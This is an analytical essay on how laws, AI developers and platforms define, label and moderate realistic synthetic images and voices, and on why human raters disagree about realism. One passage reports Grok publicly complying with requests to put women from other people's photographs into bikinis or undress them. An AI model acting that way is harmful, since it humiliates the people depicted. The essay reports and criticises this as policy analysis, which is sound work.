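
Some people who expect to lose their speech, for example from motor neurone disease, record their voices while they still can. Software can then turn what they type into speech that sounds like them. This speech is entirely synthetic, realistic and in an identifiable person's voice. A rule against all realistic imitations of real people's voices would leave these users with a voice that isn't their own.

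The Commission exempts such custom voices from marking, along with other technology that helps people with disabilities communicate. It reasons that this technology "only transforms authentic human input" and doesn't alter the meaning. The Commission otherwise requires a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. Which treatment applies depends on who chose the words and whether the voice belongs to that person. The recording alone doesn't show this, because a fraudster who typed the same sentence into the same system would get identical audio. A provider can check this much more easily when someone sets up the voice than by analysing the output.

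It is less clear whether the exemption applies when the software helps write the words. If a user types "tired, home" and the system produces two polite sentences explaining why they would like to leave, the AI has done more than transform the input. Withdrawing the exemption for that would be harsh, at least if the user approves the sentences before the system speaks them, because many people with disabilities type slowly and assistive technology is meant to save them effort.

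Deep-fake labels raise a separate problem. Someone who uses the voice at home isn't a deployer, but a councillor who uses it for official speeches might be. The Commission lists improving accessibility among the minor edits that may not create a deep fake, but that passage covers changes to existing content, and the councillor's speech is new. The councillor can argue that the speech is authentic because the words and the voice are their own. A strict reader could answer that the Commission's idea of authenticity includes how someone made the content, and that listeners to a recording might think the councillor spoke aloud. I would find the councillor's argument stronger if the Commission's definition were narrower. An explicit exemption would settle the matter.

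### From noise removal to a weapon

Suppose D shows a protest outside the town hall, and the editor continues editing after removing the noise. The table compares a simple, hypothetical list of operations with a test of meaning. The list allows technical corrections but requires a mark if a person or object is added or removed.

| Edit | List of operations | Test of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | No mark | Almost certainly unchanged |
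| Relight the scene | No mark | Unchanged if slight; changed if dusk becomes midday |
| Remove a passer-by | Mark | Probably unchanged |
| Remove a protester | Mark | Depends on the protester and the size of the crowd |
| Put a weapon in a protester's hand | Mark | Changed |

The software removes a passer-by and a protester in the same way, by deleting the figure and filling the gap with invented pavement. Only someone who understands the event can tell which figure matters. Removing one unknown protester out of 5,000 makes little difference, but removing the only person carrying a sign might make a protest look like a queue.

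Editing photographs of crowds also raises the sorites problem, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. If that is always true, someone could remove all but one grain and still have a heap. Similarly, if removing one protester never changes the meaning of a photograph, an editor could remove every protester, one at a time, without changing its meaning.

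A numerical limit doesn't solve this if each edit starts from the previous version. Suppose a rule lets an editor remove up to 2% of the people in a picture per edit. After 35 edits of 2% each, a crowd of 10,000 is down to about 4,900 (10,000 × 0.98³⁵), although every edit complied with the rule.

The exception for insubstantial alterations has this weakness, at least on a literal reading, because it compares the output with the input that the deployer provided. If that input has already been edited, the system may not have the original. A record of earlier edits would help, but the Commission doesn't require providers to keep a full history. The deep-fake definition is less vulnerable, because it concerns how the finished content would appear to viewers. A newspaper that published the picture of the half-empty square couldn't defend it by saying that each edit was small.

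Comparing the final picture with the original prevents this gradual drift, but someone still has to decide how many missing protesters are too many. Any exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would still allow an edit that removes the one protester holding a sign.

A list of edits is predictable and easy to automate, but a test of meaning can account for why an edit matters. For machine-readable marks, combining the two seems best. A short list of corrections that rarely change meaning would be exempt, face replacements and added people or objects would always be marked, and a test of meaning would decide the rest, with doubtful cases marked. An unnecessary hidden mark usually does little harm, but refusing every doubtful edit would be too strict.

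## How developers and platforms write the rule

Developers also have to choose between a predictable list and a test that needs judgement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, combine the two. One clause bans using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI has kept this wording since at least November 2025, while rewriting much of the surrounding text.

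A user breaks this clause by depicting a recognisable person without that person's consent in a way that risks confusing somebody, whatever the user's intent. The clause doesn't specify who might be confused, or how many people, so a large enough audience will nearly always satisfy "could". OpenAI lists the clause under privacy, next to a ban on facial recognition databases, which suggests that it mainly protects the person depicted.

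The picture of the mayor taking cash (A) breaks the clause. The cartoon (B) probably doesn't, because nobody will think it is a photograph. The cloned voice (G) breaks it if the voice's owner didn't agree and listeners could think the owner read the novel. The clause can't apply to the flood (C) or the restaurant receipt (E), because neither contains anybody's likeness.

Other OpenAI bans fill some of the gaps. The ban on defamation could cover B, and the ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" covers C when someone passes it off as news and E when someone attaches it to an expense claim. These bans depend on what the user does with the content, so submitting a clumsy forged receipt is still attempted fraud even if it fools nobody.

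OpenAI's help page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, is stricter about editing. It prohibits editing images of any real individual without their explicit consent, even if the result couldn't confuse anyone. Read literally, this prohibits brightening a group photograph without first getting consent from everyone in it. The later clause is much more sensible, but a user who finds both pages can't easily tell which one OpenAI enforces.

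### Other companies' triggers

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy relies mostly on intent. It bans impersonating a person, living or dead, without disclosure "in order to deceive", and bans passing off generated content as purely human work for the same purpose. A picture that people mistake for real breaks neither rule if its maker didn't intend to deceive them.

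xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, put more weight on identity and subject matter. Its January 2025 acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and violations of privacy or publicity rights. Midjourney's terms have banned images made for political campaigns or to influence an election. That rule depends on purpose, so a campaign group would break it even with the cartoon.

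Social platforms have an advantage over developers because they see the caption and the account along with the content. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. Few company rules depend so heavily on realism alone. YouTube lists a tornado moving towards a real town as an example that needs disclosure, and a person riding a unicorn as one that doesn't.

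Meta's 2024 rule requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. For still pictures, Meta relies more on technical signals that other companies' generators leave in the file. It reserves a more prominent label for content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, so that label depends on potential harm as well as realism. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Its 2024 rules also banned some content even with a label, including misleading depictions of crisis events and the likenesses of private adults who hadn't given permission.

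The stock-image library Adobe Stock has separate rules for disclosure, realism, consent and news. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, contributors must tick a box for everything they made with generative AI, realistic or not. A submission belongs in the "Photos" category if it looks as if a camera captured it and shows subjects that exist in real life, with correct anatomy. The category requires both photorealism and plausibility, so a photorealistic sphinx would go under "Illustrations". Any content based on an identifiable person needs a signed release. Contributors can't use prompts, titles or keywords that imply the content shows an actual newsworthy event.

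The last of these rules is the most useful for C. Adobe can accept the picture of the flood but reject the title "Flooding in Leeds, Tuesday night". A company that only generates images couldn't write such a rule, because it never receives the title.

| Rule | Main trigger | Photorealistic flood (C) | Invented receipt (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, likeness clause | Identity, consent, possible confusion | Not covered | Not covered |
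| OpenAI, deceit and fraud | Use | Banned if used to deceive | Banned if used to deceive |
| Google, impersonation and provenance | Intent | Covered if passed off as human work | Covered if passed off as human work |
| xAI, likeness rules | Identity, type of content | Not covered | Not covered |
| Midjourney, election rule | Purpose | Banned in a campaign | Unlikely to apply |
| YouTube | Appearance | Disclosure, in a video | Probably none |
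| Meta | Appearance, medium | Disclosure, if a video | None from the user, if a still picture |
| TikTok | Appearance; subject for bans | Label; banned as a misleading crisis event | Label |
| Adobe | Method, appearance, description | Accepted with a label and a neutral title | Probably the same, without a real brand |

### What the Model Spec leaves to other documents

OpenAI seems to have put its specific limits outside the Model Spec, which would be the natural place to define a realistic image.

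The latest version is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists the version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The note mentions new guidance on matters such as memory, personalisation and oversight, but none on images or likenesses. Mowshowitz's comparison, which found little change in substance, is consistent with this. The values on harm and honesty presumably apply to a request for picture A, but they don't specify how photographic a picture has to look before the model should refuse.

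In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI described it as one part of a broader strategy that also includes usage policies and safety protocols such as testing and monitoring, and warned that the public version may not include every detail. For realistic images, the published details are mostly in the usage policies and the system cards for each generator.

The same version has a "system" level of authority for rules that OpenAI can vary by product and by user characteristics such as age. Developers and users can't override these rules. Two OpenAI products can therefore have different limits on the same content, as happened with public figures in 2025.

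### Questions a classifier can answer

Developers tend to ask several narrow questions about who is shown, where the image came from and whether permission exists, instead of asking whether viewers could mistake it for something real. The answer to that broad question depends on who sees the image and under what caption. A narrow question, such as whether an uploaded picture shows a photorealistic child, can be answered almost entirely from the picture, so staff can label examples, train a classifier on them and count its mistakes.

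OpenAI built such a classifier for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, starting from one it used to detect under-18s in Sora. The classifier checked every uploaded image and returned one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. It was supposed to return the "child" label if an image showed both an adult and a child, or someone whose age was unclear.

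The label mattered because OpenAI didn't allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children at launch, but the generator could produce a photorealistic picture of an invented child from a text prompt, subject to OpenAI's other policies. Two pictures that looked equally real could therefore be treated differently if only one began as a photograph of a particular child. The rule was about identity, and OpenAI used photorealism as a rough sign that a real child was involved.

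OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not.

| Class | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier's recall for adults was 77.6%, so it failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as "adult". It overlooked only about 20 photorealistic people of any age, so it must have labelled at least 185 or so of the adults, about a fifth of the 919, as "child". In return, it missed only about 33 of the 1,113 children.

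It was better at judging photorealism than age. It wrongly labelled about 210 drawings and other non-photorealistic pictures as photorealistic, roughly one in nine of those in the test. (All these counts are approximate, because OpenAI rounded its percentages.)

Treating doubtful cases as children is defensible because wrongly blocking an edit does far less harm than producing a sexualised picture of a real child. The wrongly blocked edits mostly affect adults who look young, as OpenAI acknowledges. If real uploads resembled the test set, which they may not, a fifth of adults would have been unable to edit their own portraits.

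By September 2026, OpenAI had switched to a single safety model for Images 2.5. That model presumably judges age and realism while applying the whole policy, so it can take the requested edit into account, which isn't possible with three fixed labels. But when it blocks a harmless picture, outsiders may find it harder to tell which judgement was wrong.

Photorealism can also matter when nobody is likely to be fooled. Under its GPT-4o policy, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic images of graphic violence in certain contexts. A viewer who knows that such an image is fake may still find it distressing. A developer that used one "realism" score for both this rule and the rule on deception would probably set the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

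### Public figures: a block, an opt-out and an opt-in

OpenAI tried to prevent its DALL·E generators from making any image of a public figure. The rule was easy to state, but it blocked a cartoon for a history lesson as well as a fake image of a public figure taking a bribe.

With the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI replaced its earlier restriction on images of public figures with a policy that allowed images of adults by default. It wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, and it applied the same limits on violence, hateful imagery and erotic content that it used for edits of uploaded photographs of people. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

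Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI's staff didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for special protection, so anyone the models could depict would be able to decide for themselves. Jang also argued that a broad restriction feels safe because rule-makers can picture the harm it prevents, but they never see the jokes, lessons and drawings that people would otherwise have made. She thought people shouldn't have to justify everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases.

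The point about hidden drawbacks is good, and the old block is a fair example. The opt-out is harder to defend because it puts the work on the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. Two weeks after the launch, a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) described a flood of generated public figures and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or hadn't heard of the option.

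The opt-out also does little to protect satire. A mayor who opts out can block a cartoon as well as a fake photograph, and the politicians who most dislike mockery have the strongest reason to opt out. A realism test would serve satirists better because it would still allow the cartoon.

Fame also matters less once users can upload photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. A user with a photograph of a neighbour can therefore make a convincing picture of someone who wasn't in the model's training data. A list of names wouldn't catch that request unless the system also matched faces.

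OpenAI reversed the default for video. When it launched Sora 2 in September 2025, six months after the opt-out, the model didn't support text-to-video generation of public figures. OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had explicitly agreed through cameo, a feature that let users control the use of their likeness. OpenAI said it was cautious because the model's video and audio were "hyperrealistic".

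Cameo let software check whether a person had given permission to appear in videos, without predicting how viewers would react. But that permission didn't cover every possible scene, so OpenAI added classifiers for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. It conceded that some deceptive content depends too much on context for classifiers to detect easily. For that content, it relied partly on provenance measures, including visible watermarks on downloaded videos and C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of origin attached to the file.

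Within weeks, OpenAI changed the policy again after Hollywood studios and actors' unions complained that Sora 2 was generating performers without their consent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users had also made videos of dead people. OpenAI paused those of Martin Luther King Jr., which it called "disrespectful depictions", and Zelda Williams publicly objected to videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams.

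Presumably few viewers believed that King or Williams had recorded something new. People objected to using them as puppets, which a label wouldn't have fixed and a realism test wouldn't have caught. Requiring consent doesn't settle the matter either, since the dead can't opt in and somebody has to decide who speaks for them. Rosenberg points out in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that Sora can also produce people who don't exist. Nobody can consent on their behalf, yet a video of an invented eyewitness could badly mislead viewers.

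### Grok and photographs of real people

The clearest case of harm without deception came from Grok, which is built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users replied to other people's photographs, mostly of women, with public requests for Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok often complied in the same thread, so onlookers could see both the original photograph and the request. Hardly anyone who saw the exchange could have mistaken the result for a real photograph, but it still humiliated the person shown.

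X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use it but didn't restrict the images they could make. In mid-January 2026 it announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users including subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

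The new restriction depended on whether the photograph showed a real person and what clothing the edit would put them in, regardless of realism, consent or intent. That makes it easy to apply but somewhat too broad, since it also stops a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it. It is also too narrow, because an edit can degrade someone who is fully clothed. Still, for a company in the middle of a scandal, a crude rule that works the same day is probably better than a subtle one that takes months to test.

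X could hardly have fixed this by adopting OpenAI's likeness clause, because a user could argue that an edit made in public, in response to a visible request, doesn't "confuse authenticity". That argument is strong, which is a good reason to keep consent rules for sexualised images separate from any realism test.

### Bright lines and judgement

Legal theorists have long studied the choice that these companies face. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture".

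He traced it to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Until someone turns up with a toy car, the authorities have had no reason to choose between quiet in the park and the pleasure of children. When they do choose, they make the rule more definite, and they couldn't have avoided the choice by reading its words more carefully.

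"Could confuse authenticity" has the same problem. Suppose someone uses an unauthorized clone of an actor's voice to narrate a novel, and the recording opens with "narrated by AI". Listeners know that the actor didn't read it, so perhaps nothing is confused. The recording is fine if the clause exists to protect listeners, but not if it exists to protect the actor's control over the voice. OpenAI has to decide which of these it cares about, because measuring how often listeners are fooled can't settle that.

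Hart also warned against fixing a rule's meaning so firmly in advance that it decides cases nobody has thought about. The DALL·E block did this when it prevented harmless pictures of politicians as well as harmful ones.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a court supplies much of the content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, and people who want to comply with them have to spend more on working out what they require. Rules therefore make most sense for frequent, fairly uniform conduct, and standards for rare or varied conduct.

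A simple calculation shows how strongly volume favours rules. If a precise rule costs more to write but less to apply, it becomes cheaper once

number of decisions > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of each decision under the standard

Suppose, with invented figures, writing and testing the rule costs an extra $1 million, and each decision under the standard costs an extra tenth of a cent. The rule then recovers its extra cost after a billion pictures, which OpenAI's users create in less than three days.

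The calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes. A crude rule applied to billions of varied requests will get many of them wrong, and Kaplow's point about variety then favours a standard. Reasoning models also make standards cheaper to apply than when only human reviewers could do it. OpenAI leans towards standards in its October 2026 Spec, where it wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

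But predictability still matters. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said it wrote down default behaviours because having a model derive them from general principles on the spot was impractical and made the model less predictable. This reasoning applies to pictures at least as much as to writing style.

A standard is also harder to justify when a picture is generated, because the decision comes before there is a caption, an audience or any damage to consider. A court knows what happened and can look at all three, and a platform or an employer is much closer to the court's position. Using a standard at generation brings the usual unpredictability without the information that normally justifies it. This is a strong reason to use fairly bright lines at generation and leave more of the judgement to publication and enforcement.

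### The receipt

For E, a ban on realistic receipts would be clear but too broad. It would block receipts made for theatre props, lessons on household budgeting and test data for accounting software. After people used the GPT-4o generator to make fake receipts in 2025, OpenAI defended allowing them, telling TechCrunch that they could help teach financial literacy.

A standard such as "refuse if the receipt is probably for fraud" mostly catches careless people. A user who writes "my boss needs proof that I paid for dinner" reveals the intent to deceive, but a more cautious one asks for a prop, and the model can't check. Scoring the finished image for realism doesn't help either, since a good prop and a good forgery look the same.

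A few narrow rules would do more. The model could refuse to change the total on a genuine receipt or to reproduce a real restaurant's name together with its tax number, but still make receipts from invented restaurants. This would mainly allow forgeries that somebody else can detect, since an accounts department can find out that a restaurant doesn't exist. The model would also refuse a few legitimate requests, such as one from a film-maker who wants a receipt from a real café that has agreed to appear in the film.

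Metadata that identifies the receipt as AI-generated would also help, but a screenshot wouldn't preserve it. Employers can do a stronger check by comparing the receipt with the card statement, which an image generator can't alter.

### The flood

C has no equivalent of the employer who can check a bank statement, and the harm can come within minutes, as it did when a fake picture of a damaged bridge stopped trains in Lancaster. These are reasons for more caution when the image is generated. But a ban on photorealistic disasters would block game designers, insurers and people who train emergency crews, who all need the flood to look real.

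A rule can use some features of the prompt. A developer could refuse to add a broadcaster's logo or a "breaking news" banner to a realistic disaster, or to show a named real town under water as if the flood were happening now. Refusing logos and banners would hinder some film-makers, and refusing floods in real towns would hinder some climate campaigners, so exceptions for scenes with a permanent visible label would make sense. The rule would allow a disaster on an invented street with no logo or banner.

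The hoaxer can still add the false caption afterwards. YouTube's disclosure rule, TikTok's ban on misleading crisis events or Adobe's rule on titles can then apply, because the company enforcing the rule can see the claim that makes the flood deceptive.

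## How human raters label realism, and why they disagree

Since safety classifiers usually learn from people's labels, somebody has to choose the question those people answer. Suppose picture A, the photorealistic image of the mayor taking cash, gives the mayor six fingers on one hand, and a rater notices. Her answer depends on what the form asks:

- "Does this look real to you?" No, because of the finger.
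- "Would an ordinary viewer think it real?" Probably, since few people count fingers.
- "Does this break the rule?" Under OpenAI's likeness clause, she can't say until she knows whether the mayor consented.

A rater's own perception could differ from her judgement about other viewers even if she knew everything about the audience. If a picture fools 40% of people, about 40% of raters will say it looks real to them. But raters who knew that figure would all say an ordinary viewer wouldn't think it real, because most viewers don't.

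### Answering for yourself and for other people

Most experiments on realism ask people for their own impression. In *RAISE*, Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025) had 47 people rate the realness of 120 photographs and 480 generated images from 0 to 100. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an old generator. Each image got at least 23 ratings. The photographs averaged 77 and the generated images 61, and raters ranked the images fairly consistently (a rank correlation of 0.73). They disagreed most about images near the middle of the scale, some of which were real photographs.

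That consistency is probably partly due to the choice of images, because Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately picked generated images that ranged from obviously fake to convincing. The raters were 20 to 31 years old and mostly men, so their average rating isn't a good estimate of what an ordinary viewer would think.

Small changes to the question can affect raters' answers. In *SynthForensics* (2026), 118 people watched pairs of video clips and said which clip looked more realistic and which could be a fake. They judged the new synthetic clips more realistic than clips from nine older collections in 76.5% of comparisons, but still flagged 37.5% of the new clips as possible fakes.

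Asking raters how other viewers would judge an image is appealing because that is what most realism tests measure. It also avoids relying on raters' own ability to tell real images from generated ones, which varies a lot, and very accurate raters represent the public poorly. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, 34% of people who judged at least ten images got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% if everyone had guessed.

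People seem to think others are easier to fool than they are. In *Support for deepfake regulation*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland, who on average rated the influence of deepfakes on the population's opinions at 4.70 and on their own at 3.53. Participants in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) placed themselves, on average, at about the 76th percentile for detecting deepfakes. The pattern may not be universal, since the 726 respondents in Fu and Li's *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026) recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too.

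These surveys measured beliefs about influence and ability, not judgements of particular pictures. Raters asked "Would an ordinary viewer think it real?" may well answer "yes" too often, but the surveys don't show by how much. It is safer to ask many people from the likely audience whether the picture looks real to them, and count their answers.

### Judging a fact and judging a violation

One way to enforce a ban on realistic pictures of a certain kind is to have raters report whether each picture is realistic and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. The dress code, for example, banned high skin exposure, text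 or graphics on clothes, and short shorts or skirts.

One group of raters only reported which features each item had, without seeing the rule. The researchers derived factual labels from these reports by counting any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether each item broke it, which produced normative labels. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition.

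Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the factual labels implied more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest on contentious items. The two groups' judgements differed significantly for 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the factual labels went against the majority.

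Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the factual raters didn't know what the question was for, since "high skin exposure" could mean one thing at a party and another in an office. They told a third group of factual raters the purpose, such as choosing clothes for an office or school, and the gap remained.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation, because getting a fact wrong only misdescribes the world, while wrongly finding a violation could harm somebody. Another possible reason is that people consider what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) mainly concerns language models, but it compares them with people, who judge violations by a rule's purpose as well as its text. A rater who thinks a ban on realistic receipts exists to prevent expense fraud might call a prop receipt for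 a play realistic but still decide that it doesn't break the rule.

The gap also appeared in models trained on these labels. Models trained on factual labels wrongly flagged violations more often than models trained on normative ones. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the data.

So a developer who asks "Does this look real?" and blocks every "yes" will probably refuse more pictures than raters applying the actual rule would. This is uncertain because the experiments didn't test realism. They covered clothes, meals, dogs and comments, and used paid online workers in the US and Canada. The more lenient answers also aren't obviously right. OpenAI instructed its classifier to treat people of unclear age as children, deliberately removing the benefit of the doubt. A rule should specify who gets the benefit of the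 doubt, because raters will otherwise decide for themselves.

### One written standard or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own opinions, as in a survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their opinions aside and apply one written standard. A researcher studying what people find realistic needs descriptive labels, while a platform training a classifier on its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that labels collected without choosing between these aims serve neither well.

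They illustrated the difference with 60 raters and 200 Twitter posts. Twenty raters said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and they agreed 74% of the time. Another twenty applied detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. The remaining twenty got the same question as the guideline group but only a short definition of hate speech, and they agreed 73% of the time. The short definition didn't improve agreement, which suggests that one-line rules such as "could confuse authenticity" may not either.

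The vocabulary is confusing because Balagopalan and colleagues also use "descriptive", but for what this section calls factual labels. They consider both of Röttger's methods descriptive in that sense, since each asks what a post is and not whether it violates a policy. That description fits the guideline group's question a little less well, because "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" comes fairly close to asking about a violation. But Röttger's distinction is separate from theirs, and a question about realism can combine the two in four ways.

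| | Rater's own opinion | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does this look real to you? | Does this meet the guidelines' definition of photorealistic? |
| Violation | Should a site remove this as deceptive? | Does this break the site's rule? |

### What an agreement score measures

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people agree some of the time by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic for any number of raters, corrects for this. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), which used it on ratings of generated images, gives the formula as

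α = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often raters would agree if they gave the same overall mix of answers but ignored the item they were rating. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was 0.20 for raters who gave their own opinions and 0.78 for raters who had detailed guidelines.

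Careful raters can produce a low alpha. Suppose every picture in a collection would fool 40% of people, and raters report what they see. Two raters agree when both say "real" (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%) or both say "fake" (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), so observed agreement is 52%. Expected agreement is also 52%, because the mix of answers is the same for every picture. Alpha is therefore zero, even though the ratings accurately estimate the share of viewers who would be fooled, which is what a realism test needs.

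Something similar happened in *SynthForensics*. Alpha for "Which video appears more realistic?" was 0.25 overall, but only 0.02 when one clip in the pair was real footage. A better explanation than the paper's is that every one of these pairs drew a similar mix of answers, so knowing which pair a rater was watching barely helped predict their answer. The paper's explanation is that participants couldn't reliably tell the clips apart and that their answers concentrated on "equal". "Equal" did become much more common, at 37% of answers, but participants chose the real clip slightly more often (39%).

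Experts also disagree. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), two dermatologists sorted real from synthetic skin images with little agreement (kappa = 0.17). This may be due more to the images than to the dermatologists.

Conversely, an easier set of items can raise the score without any change in the raters. In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 people rated illustrated stories made by eight methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers analysed only four methods whose outputs looked less alike.

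Rare answers cause a different problem. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.6% of the time on whether a chatbot had explicitly referred to a relationship with the user, yet alpha was 0.10. The formula for alpha implies that expected agreement was about 95%, as would happen if raters answered "yes" only about 2.5% of the time. Nearly all the agreement was on cases where such a reference was obviously absent. A developer whose raters see mostly harmless pictures could report the same high percentage even if the raters agree on hardly any of the violations.

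### Four reasons to disagree

Raters can disagree because of faulty perception, missing context, an unclear rule, or different values and experience. These causes need different remedies, and a single agreement score doesn't show which cause is responsible.

Someone who overlooks the mayor's sixth finger has made a perceptual error. More raters help if most people notice the finger, since a few lapses then won't change the result, but they don't help if most people miss it. Errors can also come from tiredness. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated premise, one annotator's work was inconsistent, particularly towards the end of each batch. The researchers left that person out of the final round, which seems right given that pattern, though they acknowledge that error is hard to separate from legitimate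 variation.

Removing people just because they disagree with the majority is riskier. *SynthForensics* excluded only participants who left too much unfinished or gave the same answer almost every time, on the grounds that a minority preference isn't a mistake. That reasoning suits "Which looks more realistic?" better than "Which could be a fake?", since the second question has a correct answer. Still, removing the quarter of participants who agreed least with the others changed the study's main results by at most 1.2 percentage points.

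Raters disagree about the photorealistic flood, C, when they lack context. One imagines it on a news site and another in a video game, even if they see the picture identically and read the rule the same way. More raters would only show which setting people tend to imagine. The rating form can instead supply the caption, the account and the likely audience, or let raters answer "unsure" when these are missing. For a classifier that checks pictures before anyone has written a caption, the form can specify a hypothetical one ("suppose someone posts this as news"), although the ratings then apply to a possible use rather than the actual one.

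An unclear rule needs rewriting. Raters may agree that the cartoon of the mayor, B, would not mislead anyone about its origin and still disagree about whether "could be mistaken for real" covers the accusation in it. The enthymeme researchers revised their guidelines between batches, and agreement among three annotators (alpha) rose from 0.02 in the first batch to 0.45 in the third. The largest rise came after they narrowed which subjects counted. Practice and differences between the batches' texts may also have contributed, but the result fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines matter.

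Clearer rules don't prevent all disagreement, though. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 randomly chosen posts, settled 21 by discussion and improved the guidelines as a result. With the improved guidelines, they still disagreed on 163 posts from a set that Bluesky had moderated and 120 from a set of near misses, but on none from a set of safe posts. Most disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. A third annotator chose the label for each disputed post, but that doesn't show that the overruled annotator was wrong.

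*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a similar concentration of disagreement in boundary cases, the items that informed people label differently under the same rule. Five people labelled each item after a trial round of about 50 samples had exposed gaps in the guidelines. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time, and the paper infers from this that the remaining disagreements don't come from unclear guidelines. That inference is weak because an ambiguous word usually has two or three plausible meanings, so it would lead five raters to choose two or three different labels, not five.

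*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes asking raters which part of the rule they relied on, which is a better way to find out why they disagree. If two raters cite different clauses for the same picture, the rule probably needs revision. If they cite the same clause and still disagree, the cause is more likely to be perception, context or values.

### When the disagreement is worth keeping

Sometimes people see the same thing, know the same facts, understand the rule and still disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DIVE, to capture such differences in how people judge the harm, not the realism, of generated images. They recruited 637 people, balanced across 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Each pair was rated by people from 20 to 30 of those groups.

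Overall reliability was only 0.24. This understates how much people agree about ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which earlier raters were evenly split. But some of the disagreement was related to raters' race and gender. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score for harm to themselves than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57 (0.5 would mean no difference). For women compared with men, it was 0.55.

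The gaps shrank to 0.53 and 0.52 when the same people rated how harmful others would find the image. Researchers on offensive speech had already used this kind of question, called vicarious annotation. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) compares what offends raters with what they think offends others. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyze disagreements between people with opposing values. If raters differ about their own reactions but agree about everyone else's, they probably understand one another but have different values or experience.

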